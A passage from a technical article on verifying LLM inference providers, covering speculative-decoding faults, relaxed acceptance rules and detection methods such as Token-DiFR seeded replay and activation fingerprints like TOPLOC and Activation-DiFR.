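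The near-zero scores of BSP and DSD reflect other faults as well as the batching fault. Even with a single request, where sequences can't become misaligned, BSP matched plain decoding on at most 3.5% of texts and DSD on at most 0.2%. BSP leaves rejected tokens in its cache, and DSD draws the bonus token from the drafter instead of the target model. Batching made BSP's texts diverge earlier. On Vicuna, they agreed with plain decoding for 39.7% of their length with one request and 31.3% in batches of four. On GLM-4, the figures were 15.3% and 8.1%.

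The bonus-token error, which Zhang and colleagues at Meta also report in a 2025 paper, would be hard to notice by itself because the text could still read well. With four guesses per round and a 90% acceptance rate, about one token in six is a bonus token, so about a sixth of the text would come from the drafter with no check by the target model.

EXSPEC's throughput was up to three times higher with batches of eight than with one request, but this doesn't measure its speedup over plain decoding. In one profile, it produced 156 tokens per second, compared with EQSPEC's 96. When Zhang and colleagues simulated live traffic, the advantage shrank to between 2% and 14%. Some users also waited much longer, because EXSPEC holds requests back until it finds others of the same length. With batches of two, the slowest 1% of requests took more than 134 seconds, compared with 19 for EQSPEC.

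### What this means for vLLM and SGLang

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that all existing batch implementations violate output equivalence. This is too broad, since they count an earlier vLLM method as valid. That method copied each request once for every draft length and scored all the copies together, and the developers dropped it because it used too much memory. vLLM and SGLang now pack requests of different lengths without padding, so their batches don't have to be rectangular, but they still have to number positions correctly and discard the cache entries of rejected guesses.

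The same study compared each engine's output with and without speculation. The older version of vLLM returned the same text for 96.9% of prompts with Vicuna, 72.7% with GLM-4 and 65.6% with Qwen3. SGLang with EAGLE drafters returned the same text for 69.8% with Vicuna and 47.7% with Qwen3. Its deterministic mode raised these figures to 85.0% and 50.6%.

LMSYS reported no runs with a drafter in its tests of that mode. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the improvement on Vicuna that rounding caused most of the differences. But half of the Qwen3 texts still differed, even though the mode is designed to remove the effect of batching on rounding. Some kernels may still have depended on the pass width, as vLLM's last layer did on the L4, or the speculative path may have had a separate fault. These figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but an engine in this state would fail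 an exact comparison either way.

### Replacing a rejected guess from the wrong distribution

A correctly aligned engine can still sample from the wrong distribution when it replaces the first rejected guess. The standard rule draws the replacement from what is left of $p$ after subtracting $q$. A shortcut draws it from $p$ itself, and Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026), in *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, call this approximate variant "widely used in practice". *AutoAssumption* (2026) explains that the shortcut gives the accepted tokens too much weight.

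With Drafter 1 (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the shortcut changes the toy target's probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12 found earlier. The total variation distance from the target is half of $0.05 + 0.03 + 0.08$, or 0.08.

Unlike the correct rule, the shortcut makes the output probabilities depend on the drafter. Drafter 2, with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, leads to 0.4, 0.36 and 0.24, so A becomes too rare instead of too common, and the distance is 0.10. The distance cannot exceed the rejection rate, which is 0.1 for Drafter 1 and 0.2 for Drafter 2, because only the replacement tokens are drawn from the wrong distribution. A good drafter therefore makes the error harder to detect. Tests that use only greedy decoding cannot detect it at all, because $p$ then puts all its weight on one token and both rules return that token.

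Drawing the replacement from $p$ is correct in a different scheme, which Leviathan and colleagues describe as a non-iterative version of rejection sampling. In that scheme, the software accepts a guess with probability $p(x)/(M q(x))$, where $M$ is the largest value of $p/q$ for any token. For Drafter 1, $M$ is 2, and the accepted guesses contribute 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, half of the target's probabilities. Fresh draws from $p$ after rejections supply the other half. The acceptance rate is 50%, compared with 90% for the standard rule. The shortcut combines the standard rule's acceptance test with this scheme's replacement step.

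How much text would a checker need to notice? One way to measure this is to divide each token's probability under the faulty rule by its probability under the target, and multiply the results over the text. The ratio is 1.1 for A and B and 0.6 for C. If the provider uses the shortcut with Drafter 1, the logarithm of the product grows on average by

$$0.88 \ln 1.1 + 0.12 \ln 0.6 \approx 0.0226$$

per token. It reaches $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ after about 200 tokens, at which point the text is 100 times likelier under the faulty rule than under the correct one.

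Real text would require more tokens, because a model is nearly certain of many of them and these provide almost no evidence. If only one position in ten were as uncertain as those in the toy example, the checker would need about 2,000 tokens. The calculation also assumes that the checker knows the drafter's probabilities; otherwise, the checker would need a more general statistical test. No single token would be enough, because each is one the target model often picks.

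Engines take a related shortcut with drafters that copy from earlier text. Valluri and colleagues describe suffix decoding as approximate because a lookup supplies no probabilities, so engines accept a copied token only if it is the target's most likely one. This changes the distribution when a user has asked for sampled text. In the toy example, wherever the lookup proposes A, the text gets A every time instead of half the time.

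An exact rule exists for this case. The lookup always proposes A, so the software can treat it as a drafter that gives A probability 1. The standard rule then accepts A half the time and otherwise draws B or C in the ratio 3 to 2, which restores the target's probabilities.

### Accepting near misses on purpose

Some developers knowingly change the distribution for speed. Cai, Li and colleagues popularized the idea in *Medusa* (2024), arguing that an engine usually need not match the original model's distribution. Their "typical acceptance" keeps a guess if its probability under the target model exceeds a threshold, which is lower when the model is less certain. *Hydra* (2024), which improves on Medusa's drafting heads, tested the rule at five thresholds. Neither Medusa nor the basic Hydra reached the quality of ordinary sampling at any of them, though an improved version, Hydra++, did at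 one.

Production engines offer relaxed acceptance rules too. Sharma notes that TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference engine, can accept a guess in greedy decoding if its probability exceeds a fixed fraction of the top token's, and that SGLang has a similar option for sampling. At temperature 1, a fraction of 0.5 corresponds to a gap of 0.69 between the guess's logit and the top token's.

NVIDIA's *Pushing Latency Boundaries*, a guide to running the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fast, relaxes the acceptance rule only while the model is thinking. During that phase, a guessed token is accepted if it is among the few most likely tokens and its probability is within a set distance of the top token's. The strict rule returns once the final answer begins. The relaxed rule can still change the answer, because the model bases its answer on the thinking text.

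### MARS

Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, accept the target's second choice when its logit is close to that of the first choice. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two highest logits, the software keeps a guess that matches the second choice when

$$\frac{z_2}{z_1} > 0.9$$

The software always keeps a guess that matches the model's first choice. It also keeps a different guess if the ratio is high enough, and otherwise replaces it with the first choice. In one example, the model ranked "nice" slightly above the drafter's "lovely", and the software kept "lovely" because the ratio was 0.911. In another, the model ranked "walk" above "work" with a ratio of 0.728, and the software rejected "work".

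Song and colleagues say the model has little preference when the ratio is above 0.9, but the ratio doesn't measure preference well. If the top logit is 20, the rule accepts any gap below 2, and a token 2 logits below the top one is about seven times less likely. If the top logit is 30, the gap can be nearly 3, which makes the second token about 20 times less likely.

The logit ratio can also change while the probabilities stay the same. Logits of 20 and 18.5 have a ratio of 0.925, so the rule accepts the second token. Subtracting 10 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the ratio to 0.85, so the rule rejects the same token. The target model samples from the softmax probabilities, but Song and colleagues prefer logits because they think the softmax exaggerates the model's confidence when logits are large. Their plot for Qwen3-8B shows accepted tokens across the full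 range of probability ratios.

Using drafters from EAGLE-3, a later version of EAGLE, MARS ran six models 8% to 23% faster than EAGLE-3 did with the strict rule. The largest gain was on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from 3.24 to 4.00 times the speed of plain decoding. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 went from 2.95 to 3.42 times.

MARS mostly preserved output quality. In greedy decoding, Qwen3-8B solved 95.0% of school maths problems with MARS, 95.9% with the strict rule and 96.7% without speculation, while its code scores rose slightly. Translation was more sensitive. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, Vicuna-13B fell from 22.62 to 21.50. Qwen3-32B lost 0.25 points at the threshold of 0.9 and 3.7 at 0.84.

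Some scores went up, which is also evidence of a changed distribution. At temperature 1, Qwen3-32B solved 85.7% of the school maths problems without speculation and 91.7% with MARS and drafts of 15 tokens. A method that preserved the distribution could produce such a gain only by chance. The rule itself may explain the gain, because the published algorithm, followed literally, never outputs the target's third choice. In the toy example, with a top logit of 20 and Drafter 1's samples, the probabilities become 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Sampling then behaves as if the user had set a lower temperature, and the same model scored 93.4% without speculation at temperature 0.2. However, Song and colleagues write that strict rejection makes the model resample from the target's full distribution, so their software may differ from the algorithm as printed.

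### A budget for regret

MARS judges every token separately, so small departures from the target can add up over a long text. Feng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Speculative Decoding*, limit the total. They define the regret of a guess $x_i$ as the distance between its logit and that of the target's top token $y_i$, and with $K$ guesses in a draft they require

$$r_i = z_i(y_i) - z_i(x_i), \qquad \frac{r_i}{K - i + 1} \le g$$

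The division loosens the rule near the start of a draft, where a rejection would waste more guesses. The software also limits each draft to $M$ mismatches and each request to a total regret of $B$. The main experiments use $g = 0.25$, $M = 2$ and $B = 8$.

Suppose a draft of seven guesses differs from the target's choice at positions 2, 5 and 7, with regrets of 0.9 and 0.6 at the first two. The strict rule would keep one guess and add the target's token, for two tokens in all. Here $0.9/6 = 0.15$ and $0.6/3 = 0.2$ are both below 0.25, so the software accepts both mismatches. It rejects the third because the limit is two per draft. The software therefore keeps six guesses and adds the target's token, getting seven tokens from the same pass and using 1.5 of its budget of 8. It can reuse the guesses at positions 3, 4 and 6 because the pass scored them with the earlier guesses in the context.

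With a budget of 0, the method is strict greedy decoding. A budget of 8 is fairly large. It allows the accepted mismatches in one text to be, together, up to $e^8$ (about 3,000) times less likely than the target's own choices at those positions, because regret is the logarithm of a probability ratio.

Feng and colleagues measured gains of 3% to 15% over strict speculation. The table gives some of their results.

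| Target and drafter | Task | Speed gain | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, DSpark | school maths | 10.1% | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B, DSpark | harder maths | 11.7% | +1.17 |
| Qwen3-14B, DSpark | code | 6.9% | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, EAGLE-3 | school maths | 15.3% | −1.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Medusa | school maths | 6.7% | −1.52 |

At the same maximum regret, the budgeted method gave a larger speedup than a MARS-style rule, with 6.5% against 5.3% on school maths and 9.7% against 6.0% on the harder problems. The accuracy changes are small and go both ways, and some are probably noise. The settings came from a test on 128 problems, in which the chosen budget raised accuracy by 2.34 points, or three problems.

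On both sets of maths problems, the text of more than 95% of Qwen3-14B's outputs differed from what the strict rule produced. Feng and colleagues report this and advise users to test answer quality separately for each target model, drafter and type of task.

### Skipping part of the scoring pass

An engine can also keep the acceptance rule and make the scores cheaper. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Speculative Decoding with Sparse Computation in Verification*, skip parts of the target model during the scoring pass:

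- In attention, the model reads only the blocks of the cache that look most relevant to the first token in the pass, plus the beginning and end of the text.
- In the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, it drops channels whose activation is close to zero.
- In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, it leaves out the sub-networks with the smallest weights.

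The standard rule, applied to these scores, preserves the thinned-out model's distribution rather than the full model's. The target model runs only during the scoring pass, so the full model never contributes to the generated text.

With all three shortcuts, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 98 to 96 on school maths, from 82 to 81 on harder maths and from 58 to 53 on college maths. Its scores on summarisation and two question-answering benchmarks rose by 0.5 to 2.4 points. Differences of a few points may be noise. When Wang and colleagues skipped up to two, three or four of the eight sub-networks per token, the harder maths score changed from 82 to 80, 87 and 75 respectively. They report how much computation each shortcut skips and how many guesses are accepted, but no running times, so the speed gain is unknown.

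### Similar scores, a different model

Developers of relaxed acceptance rules reasonably argue that users want correct answers, and that "37 × 48" is as good as "48 × 37". When a model barely prefers one word to another, insisting on its first choice slows generation and does little to improve the answer. Benchmark results mostly support this argument, at least at moderate settings.

A customer who pays for a particular model may still object. As with rounding, a steady average score can hide changed answers, and the benchmarks cover only a few kinds of work. Every relaxed rule also gives the drafter some influence over the text, so replacing the drafter changes what the customer receives. Feng and colleagues say that their budget does not guarantee correct or safe answers.

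Under relaxed acceptance, a checker who replays greedy text finds tokens that the target model would not have chosen, and rounding rarely explains the logit gaps. When Khan and R ran Qwen3-0.6B with passes five tokens wide, rounding noise was at most 0.375 at 99% of positions, whereas MARS accepts gaps of up to 2 when the top logit is 20. Unless the provider discloses the rule, the checker can't tell it from altered weights.

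If the provider discloses the rule, the checker can test part of it. With Feng and colleagues' settings and seven-token drafts, no accepted mismatch should have a regret above $7 \times 0.25 = 1.75$, and the total regret should stay below 8, plus an allowance for rounding. The checker can't test the per-draft limit without knowing where each draft began.

The allowance also gives a dishonest provider some room to cheat. Khan and R's figures suggest that rounding the weights to 4 bits would cause about 95 mismatches in 500 tokens, which would exceed the budget if the average regret were above 0.08. Rounding them to 8 bits would cause about eight mismatches, which would fit within the budget unless their average regret were a full logit.

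## Token-DiFR: checking tokens by replay with a shared seed

A checker who replays greedy text knows which token belongs at every position. Sampled text is harder to check, because at temperature 1 the target model could have picked any of several tokens, and a model with 4-bit weights usually picks one of the same few. But if the checker also knows the seed, they can reproduce the random numbers used in sampling. Given those numbers, the model, the settings and the text so far, an exact computation can return only one token.

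In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues turned this into a test called Token-DiFR (Token-Divergence-From-Reference). The test tolerates rounding, so it doesn't need the matching hardware and software that an exact comparison requires. Earlier sections used a few of its measurements.

### Scoring one token

The checker needs the prompt, the provider's text, the seed, the sampling settings and a trusted copy of the model, and proceeds as follows.

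1. The checker feeds the prompt and the claimed output through the trusted copy in one prefill pass, which gives the logits $z$ at every position.
2. The checker applies the agreed cut-offs. Top-k keeps the $k$ likeliest tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$.
3. From the seed, the checker regenerates the Gumbel noise $G_v$ for each position and computes $s_v = z_v + T G_v$ for every remaining token.
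4. The token with the highest sum, $\hat t$, is the one the trusted copy would have picked. The claimed token $t^*$ gets the score

$$\min\left(s_{\hat t} - s_{t^*},\ \Delta_{\max}\right)$$

If the two tokens are the same, the score is 0. If the cut-offs removed the claimed token, it gets the maximum, $\Delta_{\max}$.

Here is one position with the toy target's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 written as logits, and random numbers of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3.

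| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 20.00 | 19.49 | 19.09 |
| Gumbel noise | 0.37 | 0.67 | −0.19 |
| Sum | 20.37 | 20.16 | 18.90 |
| Score if the provider claims this token | 0 | 0.21 | 1.47 |

An honest provider returns A unless rounding raises B's logit by more than 0.21 relative to A's. If 4-bit weights put B's logit 0.3 too high, the provider returns B and the checker records 0.21. The provider would return C only with a much larger error or different random numbers.

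Karvonen and colleagues multiply the noise by the temperature instead of dividing the logits by it. Both methods choose the same token, but multiplying the noise keeps the score in logit units, so a checker can compare scores across requests that used different temperatures.

### From scores to a threshold

The checker can't reliably detect cheating from a single token's score, because an honest provider sometimes returns the checker's second choice and a cheating provider usually returns the token the checker picked. The checker therefore averages the scores over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it first scores a calibration set of text that trusted machines generated with the agreed model and settings.

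Clipping matters because a few scores are large even when the provider is honest. For Qwen3-8B on matching hardware, 99.9% of the scores were at most 0.21, but about one in 100,000 was above 4.28. The sampling cut-offs probably cause some of these. If rounding moves an unlikely token across the top-p boundary, the checker may pick a token that the provider's sampler had excluded. A single score of 4.28 adds 0.014 to the average of a 300-token batch, as much as some real faults do. Clipping the score to 0.21 reduces its contribution to 0.0007.

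Karvonen and colleagues found that clipping at the 99.9th percentile of honest scores works well for detecting quantization. Clipping at the 99.999th percentile is better for detecting rare sampling bugs because it keeps the extreme scores that such bugs produce. A well-chosen limit can reduce the number of tokens a checker needs by a factor of more than five.

### Three models, nine configurations

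Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each model answered 2,000 chat prompts in each of nine configurations, with up to 512 tokens per answer. They give the total as about a million tokens per configuration, though their tables list between 380,000 and 810,000.

In the reference configuration, vLLM ran the model in bfloat16 on an Nvidia H200 at temperature 1, with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 50. The four honest variants used, respectively, four H200s, one A100 (an older GPU), four A100s, and Hugging Face's library in place of vLLM. The four faulty variants used, respectively, a key-value cache stored in 8 bits, 4-bit weights, a temperature of 1.1, and a different seed. The reference configuration then replayed every text. The ranges in the table cover the three models, and the average scores leave out tokens that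 the checker's cut-offs removed.

| Provider's configuration | Tokens matching the checker's pick | Average score | Tokens outside the checker's cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the checker's | 99–99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01–0.05% |
| vLLM on other GPUs | 97–99% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.04–0.12% |
| Hugging Face | 95–99% | 0.00–0.06 | 0.05–0.24% |
| 8-bit cache | 96–97% | 0.01–0.02 | 0.28–0.40% |
| 4-bit weights | 92–93% | 0.04–0.05 | 0.85–1.14% |
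| Temperature 1.1 | 97–99% | 0.00 | 0.40–0.85% |
| Different seed | 76–85% | 0.27–0.51 | 0.01–0.05% |

Karvonen and colleagues report that honest runs match on over 98% of tokens, but this does not hold for Qwen3-30B-A3B on a single A100 or in Hugging Face's library. Even 4-bit weights leave more than 90% of tokens unchanged, so detection takes many tokens. In 300 tokens, a provider using 4-bit weights would produce about 22 mismatches, compared with three to six for an honest provider.

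Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen batch from the faulty provider gets a higher average score than a randomly chosen honest batch. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also report a stricter AUC that considers only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. The table gives the stricter figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

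| Tokens in the batch | Different seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The main claim is that 300 tokens reveal 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, but this is the ordinary AUC (0.9993). With false alarms limited to 1%, the AUC at 300 tokens is 0.977, and a careful checker would use closer to 1,000 tokens. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to catch a large fault, while detecting an 8-bit cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000.

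The seed also makes the check harder to fool. A checker without the seed can compute cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p(t^*)$, as a measure of how unlikely the provider's tokens are under the trusted copy. Degraded models produce text with slightly higher cross-entropy, but a provider can compensate by lowering the temperature. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with 4-bit weights at temperature 0.89 and got a cross-entropy of 0.37, against 0.38 for the honest model. A cross-entropy detector then did little better than guessing. The average Token-DiFR score still rose from 0.05 to 0.06, because lowering the temperature doesn't restore the tokens that the honest model would have produced with that seed.

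### Why mixed hardware weakens detection

A checker who accepts several GPU types or engines has to set the threshold above the scores of all of them. This makes little difference on the two smaller models. But on Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest runs on an A100 had an average score of 0.02, the same as runs with an 8-bit cache on an H200. Pooling the honest vLLM runs completely hid the change of temperature (last column above). It also hid a simulated bug in which the sampler ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked one of the top two at random.

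When the provider's set-up matched the checker's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even these faults. Karvonen and colleagues could also detect the bug in the pooled runs by keeping only the most extreme 0.01% of scores and setting the rest to zero, which gave a strict AUC of 1 with 10,000 tokens.

Switching from vLLM to Hugging Face's library changed the scores more than switching GPUs did. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the library's text had an average score of 0.06, higher than the 0.05 for text from 4-bit weights, although the 4-bit text had almost five times as many tokens outside the cut-offs. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face run out of their default pool because they considered the difference too large to count as noise. They don't know whether the mixture-of-experts design or some detail of the engines causes it. Whether a provider using Hugging Face's library counts as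 honest depends on what it promised the customer, and the threshold has to reflect that.

A checker could avoid the tolerance by reproducing the provider's rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) emulates the arithmetic of several Nvidia GPUs in software and recovers bit-identical results without the same hardware. The checker needs to know how the provider's software arranged the computation. If the provider uses speculative decoding, that would presumably include the width of every pass.

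### What a replay costs and requires

Token-DiFR takes one prefill pass per text, and the provider doesn't have to compute or send anything extra. At a few dollars per million generated tokens, generating 10,000 tokens costs a few cents, and replaying them should cost less. Long prompts raise the cost because the replay has to process them too. Karvonen and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of requests, since a wrong configuration usually affects every one.

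Each batch contains thousands of tokens, so the result applies to the batch, not to any single answer. If a provider sent one request in ten to a 4-bit copy of the model, the average score would rise by only about 0.005, less than it does with an 8-bit cache. To detect this, a checker would need a larger sample or enough tokens from each answer to score it separately.

The checker needs the model's weights, so Token-DiFR works for open-weight models and for providers who check their own traffic. Customers of a closed model never have the weights, the full context and the seed, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for proving that a provider ran the advertised model. Karvonen and colleagues (ICML 2026) presented the method as a check on open-weight models and noted that a checker who knows the seeds can verify any logged request afterwards.

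The checker must also reproduce the sampler. In an open engine such as vLLM, this takes a few dozen lines of code. vLLM also accepts a separate seed for each request. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers adopt one common sampler, or offer it as an option.

### Speculative decoding remains untested

All these experiments sampled one token at a time. Karvonen and colleagues name speculative decoding as a limitation. They left it out because the version of vLLM they used, 0.10.0, didn't yet support it, and because each of the many speculative methods would need a slightly different check. vLLM has since added support, but as of December 2026 there seems to be no published test of seeded replay on text generated with speculative decoding.

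At temperature 0, the existing method should still work. The noise disappears, and the score is the gap between the checker's top logit and the claimed token's logit. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, the speculative token was the runner-up at 45 of the 47 places where speculation changed the text, so its score would be 0.023 at most.

Relaxed acceptance would be easier to detect. This score is the same quantity as the regret that Feng and colleagues limit in their budgeted method. A provider who used the whole budget of 8 on a 500-token answer would average 0.016 per token, about the same as with an 8-bit cache.

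Sampled text is the difficult case. Suppose a provider honestly uses the standard acceptance rule, but the checker assumes plain Gumbel-Max. The provider's token is a proper sample from the target, but it is mostly unrelated to the noise the checker regenerates, so the scores should look roughly like those from a wrong seed. This is inferred rather than measured, but a short calculation gives the expected size of the scores.

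Take $T = 1$ and use $\ln p(v)$ as the logits. The highest of the sums $\ln p(v) + G_v$ is on average 0.577, the mean of the Gumbel noise, because the probabilities add up to 1. If the provider chose token $t$ without regard to this noise, its sum is on average $\ln p(t) + 0.577$. Averaged over the tokens the provider might choose, the score before clipping is

$$0.577 - \left(\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v) + 0.577\right) = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

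This is the entropy of the target's distribution, a measure of how uncertain the model is. For the toy target it is 1.03. Karvonen and colleagues' measurements fit the formula closely. With a wrong seed, the average scores were 0.27 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 0.38 for Qwen3-8B and 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B. The average surprise of the honest text, which estimates the entropy, was 0.27, 0.38 and 0.50 respectively.

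An honest provider using speculative decoding would therefore score five to thirteen times as high as one with 4-bit weights, and about 100 tokens would be enough to flag it. The scores would be lower if the engine drafted with the same noise that the checker regenerates, because the drafter's pick would then often agree with the target's.

The checker can also use the formula to interpret the alarm. If the average score is close to the average surprise, the likely cause is a mismatch in the random numbers, due to a wrong seed, a different sampler or speculation. The checker can then fall back on cross-entropy, which doesn't use the seed. However, cross-entropy needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as quantization, and a provider can manipulate it through the temperature.

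### Logging how each token arose

In an appendix, Karvonen and colleagues sketch an extension that covers the standard acceptance rule. The provider labels every token as one of three types: accepted from the draft, resampled after a rejection, or bonus. The checker runs one prefill pass of the target and one of the drafter over the whole text to get both models' probabilities at every position. It then computes how likely each token was, given its label, the seed and some rounding noise. The target's pass takes most of the compute, since the drafter is usually small.

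Engines already have this information. vLLM's *rejection sampler* page describes the output as the sum of accepted, recovered and bonus tokens, where "recovered" means resampled. Logging it would take less than two bits per token. But the checker also needs the drafter and its settings, and the drafter may be private.

In the toy example, each label allows the following tokens before the checker takes the seed into account.

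| Label | With Drafter 1 (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | With Drafter 2 (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | A 56%, B 33%, C 11% | A 37.5%, B 37.5%, C 25% |
| Resampled | C only | A only |
| Bonus | A 50%, B 30%, C 20% | A 50%, B 30%, C 20% |

The first row comes from the smaller of the two probabilities for each token, and the second from what is left of the target's probabilities after subtracting the drafter's. If a provider using Drafter 1 logs a resampled B, something is wrong. With the seed, each label allows only one token. An accepted token must be the one the drafter's noise selects, and a bonus token must be the one the target's noise selects.

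In the second row, B is impossible only because both models give it exactly 0.3. If rounding changes the provider's target probabilities from 0.3 to 0.301 for B and from 0.2 to 0.199 for C, the remainders are 0.001 for B and 0.099 for C, so an honest provider would resample B about once in 100 rejections. The closer the drafter is to the target, the smaller the remainders and the more rounding distorts them, so the checker needs a score that tolerates such errors.

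In the Monte Carlo variant of Token-DiFR, the checker adds small random errors to the logits, runs the provider's sampling procedure on the result, and repeats this, say, 1,000 times. The checker then calculates the share of trials that return the claimed token, adds a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of 0, and uses the logarithm of the sum as the score. To save time, Karvonen and colleagues add the errors only to the 100 highest logits and discard the rest.

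For a speculative provider, the checker would add errors to both models' logits. Suppose Drafter 1 proposes A and the acceptance draw is 0.833, almost exactly the acceptance probability of 5/6. About half the trials would return A and the rest would return C, so neither token would count heavily against the provider. The method works for any sampler that the checker can run, but with 1,000 trials the checker can't distinguish a token that has a one in 10,000 chance from one that is impossible.

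A plain replay also has to apply top-p and top-k at exactly the positions where the engine does. According to the same vLLM page, the engine's rejection sampler receives bonus tokens from outside so that the engine can apply these cut-offs to them, which it doesn't support for other tokens. If a provider runs such an engine and the checker applies top-p of 0.95 to every position, some accepted tokens will fall outside the cut-off and get the maximum score.

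### What the log lets a provider choose

The provider writes the log, and the procedure that Karvonen and colleagues sketch tests each token under its label but doesn't test the label itself. A dishonest provider could exploit this. What follows is again reasoning rather than an experimental result.

In the earlier example, the seed gave 0.55 for the draft draw and 0.5 for the acceptance test, and the software accepted Drafter 1's guess, A. Suppose the seed also gives 0.7 for a bonus draw. The correct record is "A, accepted". But "C, resampled" also fits its label, because C is the only token a rejection allows. So does "B, bonus", because 0.7 falls in B's part of the target's distribution. If a cheaper model produced B or C, the provider could choose the label that makes the token look correct.

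The checker can close part of this gap by recomputing the acceptance test. If the draw is 0.5 and the acceptance probability is 0.83, the draft token can't have been rejected. Only draws close to the acceptance probability leave doubt. Bonus tokens are harder to check because they depend on where a draft ended. If the draft length is fixed, the checker can count the accepted tokens to find where a bonus token must come. But some drafters in vLLM allow the length to vary, and the provider can then claim that a draft ended just before any position.

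The provider then has two legitimate candidates at every position, the outcome of the draft and the bonus token. Both are independent samples from the target model, so they should differ about as often as picks made with two different seeds. In Karvonen and colleagues' wrong-seed runs, that was 15% to 24% of positions, which would let the provider choose between two different tokens 75 to 120 times in a 500-token answer. A provider could use these choices to favour a cheaper model's tokens or to hide a message in the text. Deriving the draft length from the seed would remove this freedom, but the engine could no longer adapt its drafts to the load.

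Drafter-invariant sampling removes it without a log. Each position has one valid token, the one the target model picks with the seed's noise, so the checker can use plain Token-DiFR without knowing the drafter. Zeng and Zanette's tree method works this way, and a checker who knows the seed and the hash function behind its random numbers could regenerate the noise. They tested the method's speed but not its use for checking. It stayed faster than plain decoding on a busy server. With 64 concurrent requests, it was 1.19 times as fast in SGLang and 1.28 times as fast in vLLM.

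A provider could still generate the text with a cheap model and run the claimed model over it afterwards. Song treats this as cheating only if some of the final tokens break the sampling rule. If they all follow it, the provider has done speculative decoding with the cheap model as the drafter. Under drafter-invariant sampling, the checker can test whether the tokens follow the rule using only the tokens and the seed.

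This doesn't extend to every fast variant. Zeng and Zanette's second mode keeps the standard acceptance rule, and a checker would need labels for the text it produces. For Rowan and colleagues' conditional method, a checker would need a log of the drafts themselves.

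## Checks that need no seed: activation fingerprints, distribution tests and greedy audits

Speculative decoding complicates a seeded replay because the checker has to know how the engine used its random numbers. A checker can avoid this problem by testing the model's activations, the distribution of many sampled outputs, or greedily decoded output, none of which depend on those numbers.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

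A single token gives a checker little evidence, since even quantizing the weights to 4 bits leaves most tokens unchanged. The final hidden state, the vector from which the model computes its logits, gives much more. In a modern LLM it has 4,096 or more entries, and altered weights shift nearly all of them slightly, even when the chosen token stays the same. Sending the whole vector would take at least 8 kilobytes per token in a 16-bit format, so the provider sends a compressed fingerprint. The checker runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares fingerprints.

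TOPLOC, a method from 2025, keeps the 128 largest entries of the vector and encodes their positions and values as a polynomial. As a toy example with two entries, suppose positions 2 and 4 hold the values 5 and 9. The line $2x+1$ passes through both points, so the provider sends only the coefficients 2 and 1. If the checker's largest entries are also at positions 2 and 4, it evaluates the line there and compares the results with its own values, say 5.1 and 8.9. If they were at 2 and 7 instead, the line would give 15 at position 7, probably far from the real value. With 128 entries and two bytes per coefficient, a fingerprint takes 256 bytes, or 8 bytes per token if the provider sends one for every 32 tokens.

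Karvonen and colleagues propose a simpler fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. The provider and the checker generate the same random matrix $P$ from a shared seed, which has nothing to do with the sampler's seed. The matrix has $k$ rows of length 1, at right angles to each other. Each side multiplies its vector by $P$, and the score is the distance between the results:

$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert_2$$

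A random projection from $D$ entries to $k$ shrinks all distances by roughly the same factor, about $\sqrt{k/D}$, so vectors that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart. The error is larger for small $k$. With $k = 8$, the squared distance is typically off by about 50%, so the checker averages over several tokens to reduce the error.

Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens than Token-DiFR. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with a strict AUC of 0.985 from two tokens, while Token-DiFR reached 0.977 from 300. For detecting the 8-bit cache, Activation-DiFR reached 0.929 from eight tokens and Token-DiFR 0.930 from 3,000.

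The provider has to send extra data, and the table shows how many bytes per token a checker with an H200 needed to detect an 8-bit cache in 32 tokens.

| Model and provider's GPU | Strict AUC | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, H200 | 0.95 | 0.125 | 0.219 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, H200 | 0.9999 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 | 0.95 | 0.156 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 | 0.9999 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
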